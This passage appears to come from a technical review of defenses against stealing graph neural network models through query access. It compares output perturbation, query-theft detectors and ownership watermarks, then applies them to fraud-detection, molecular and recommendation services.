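| Strong noise | The value of each answer | Runs an attack with and without it | 0.2 | Under 0.05 GB | The thief's copy stays good |
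| Two-bit rounding | The value of each answer | Runs an attack with and without it | 0.4 | Under 0.05 GB | Customers often lose as much as the thief |
| Label only | The scores | Runs an attack with and without it | 0 | Under 0.05 GB | Labels are enough to make a copy |
| PRADA | Access to useful answers | Replays traffic from known thieves and honest customers | 3.1 | Grows with the account's history | One cutoff doesn't suit every graph |
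| Adaptive misinformation | Access to useful answers | Replays traffic from known thieves and honest customers | 33.9 | Under 0.05 GB | Treats ordinary queries as theft |
| ADAGE | Access to useful answers | Replays traffic from known thieves and honest customers | 2.2 | 3–14 ms per query | The thief opens several accounts |

A median can hide large losses on individual graphs, such as those from two-bit rounding on CiteSeer and from PRADA on Cora.

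### Combining defenses

Zhao and colleagues mostly tested defenses one at a time, and they list "sequential defenses" as an open setting. Much of what follows is therefore inferred from how the methods work.

Adding noise to a model's outputs or rounding them doesn't affect a watermark test on copied weights, because the weights don't include those changes. If the thief instead extracts the model by training a surrogate on the perturbed outputs, the surrogate might inherit less of the watermark.

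Across the benchmark's three kinds of output and three query budgets, surrogates passed 12% to 15% of SurviveWM's tests on Cora and 5.3% to 5.5% on RomanEmpire. Both ranges are close to chance, so restricting the output could not weaken the watermark further.

WGLE is more likely to conflict with perturbation, because rounding can erase the small differences that store its bits. An owner who wants surrogates to inherit this watermark should return unrounded scores. A feature trigger needs only labels, so it combines more easily with label-only output.

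Detection and watermarking should work well together, because detection acts during the theft and watermarking acts afterward. But their accuracy losses may add up. If they do, combining a feature trigger with ADAGE would reduce accuracy for honest customers by about five points.

ADAGE could also provide evidence of theft if the service records every answer in which it swapped scores. The owner could later check whether a suspect model repeats those mistakes. This would work like DAWN, except that a thief whose queries cover most of the graph would receive many more wrong answers. As with DAWN, a surrogate GNN might fail to memorize them.

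### Hiding a copy behind the same defenses

A thief who offers a stolen model as a service can perturb its answers too. The benchmark's marker inputs give a rough idea of how well this would hide a watermark. On RomanEmpire, two-bit rounding preserved 56% of the marker labels. If it preserved the same share of a copied model's trigger answers, the copy would still score about 11 hits out of 20.

RomanEmpire has 18 classes, so an unrelated model that guesses would get six or more hits in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. The rounded copy would get six or more in over 99% of tests. Rounding would also lower the thief's accuracy by 7.6 points. Strong noise would hide the copying even less, since it preserved 82% of the marker labels. An embedded trigger may survive rounding and noise better than these ordinary markers, because the model has learned to give the trigger's secret answer with high confidence.

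Query detection could hide more of the watermark, but it would also reduce the copy's accuracy much more, by nearly half. Adaptive misinformation preserved 48.5% of the marker labels on Cora, so with a cutoff of nine hits out of 20, a copy behind this defense would escape about three times in ten. With 200 triggers, the owner would expect 97 hits from the copy, against about 29 from an unrelated model.

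ADAGE would hardly affect a short test. Even if 20 triggers fell into 20 different communities out of 300, the probability of a swap would stay around 0.02%. ADAGE could affect a test with hundreds of inputs, but the owner could spread the inputs over several accounts, as a thief would.

A thief can most easily disguise a stolen model by returning only labels. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and it blocks WGLE, GrOVe, COPYCOP and CREDIT, which all need scores or embeddings. Every owner should therefore have at least one ownership test that works with labels alone.

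### A fraud-detection service that returns labels

Suppose a company checks payments for 50 banks. A bank sends an account number, and the service returns "fraudulent" or "legitimate". It gives no scores to round or blur, so the company could only perturb its answers by returning wrong labels. A wrong label can block a legitimate payment or let a fraudulent one through, which rules out output perturbation.

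The company can gain more by restricting what customers may send. In the setting that Cheng and colleagues study, the customer names a node and the service looks it up in its own graph. Customers can't upload invented graphs to such a service, which rules out data-free attacks, and they can't repeat a query with altered edges. If each bank may ask only about its own accounts, a thief with one bank's login sees only that bank's part of the graph. No experiment described here measures how much these restrictions help, but they don't reduce accuracy for honest banks.

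ADAGE is a poor fit because a bank may screen all its accounts every night. A detector like ATOM could run in the background and alert an employee without changing any labels.

The company should prefer a fingerprint that works with labels, such as CITED, to prove ownership. CITED leaves the model unchanged, whereas a feature trigger may lower performance by about three points and gives criminals something to exploit. CITED should also recognize an unmodified copy of the weights, since an exact copy gives the same answers on every test node.

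We recommend that the company return only labels, restrict each bank to its own accounts and register a CITED fingerprint before launch. But if the thief's service also accepts only account numbers, the company can't send it the test nodes to check the fingerprint, and a neutral judge would need direct access to the suspect model.

### A molecular model whose weights go to partners

If a drug company gives ten partners a model that labels molecules as toxic or safe, and the partners run it on their own computers, the company can't perturb the model's answers or monitor queries. It needs a watermark in the weights, preferably a different one for each partner.

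WGLE can't protect a model that gives one answer per molecule. The best-supported choice is the watermark that uses a secret subgraph, planted in randomly generated graphs, as its trigger. In its original test on NCI1, it reduced a GraphSAGE model's accuracy by only 0.7 points. The company would fine-tune ten copies, each with a different key, then test each copy and register its hash before delivery.

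If a copy leaks, the company tries all ten keys on it. With two classes and 20 triggers per key, an unrelated model that guesses at random matches a key on 18 or more triggers about once in 5,000 tests. Trying ten keys raises the chance of a false match to about one in 500. The company should check this rate on independent models and use longer keys if it is too high.

This protects the company against a partner who passes the file on, but much less against one who wants to remove the watermark. A partner with the weights can query the model without limit and train a surrogate that doesn't inherit the key. Two partners could also average their copies' weights, which might weaken both watermarks. That risk is an inference from the copies' common origin.

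The company should therefore send watermarked weights only to partners it trusts and can hold to a contract. It can give other partners access through a server, where it can at least limit and record their queries.

### A recommendation service that returns scores

A service might score shoppers for 20 product categories and sell the results to 5,000 shops, which use the scores to rank the categories. Label-only output would remove most of what the shops pay for. Two-bit rounding would do similar damage, because with evenly spaced levels every score below one sixth becomes zero, and most of the 20 scores would be below that.

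Most shops ask only about their own shoppers, as ADAGE assumes. The company can replay old query logs to see how much of the graph honest shops cover, then set a limit that nearly all of them stay below. When an account reaches the limit, the company should stop answering and ask for an explanation instead of silently returning wrong scores. Shops below the limit receive unaltered answers. Checking business registrations would make it harder for a thief to open several accounts.

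A thief can still stay below the limit and copy part of the model. To catch them, the company can add the version of WGLE that uses the training graph, which lowers accuracy by about two points. The surrogate can learn the watermark because the service returns full scores. A hard limit suits WGLE better than ADAGE's swaps, which could scramble the watermark's bits.

The company would need to adapt the ownership test, because a careful thief sees only part of the watermark. Suppose the thief queries 20% of the graph and sees 40 of the 200 marked edges. In Li and Liu's tests, surrogates matched about 89% of the bits on most graphs. At that rate, the thief's surrogate would match about 36 of the 40 bits the thief saw and, by chance, about half of the other 160. That makes about 116 of 200, or 58%, which is below WGLE's cutoff of 75%.

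The company's logs show which edges each account could have learned. If it tests only an account's 40 edges, fair coin flips would match at least 36 of them about once in ten million attempts. Repeating the test for all 5,000 shops raises the chance of a false match to about one in 2,000. The company should still run the same search on independent models before it accuses a customer.
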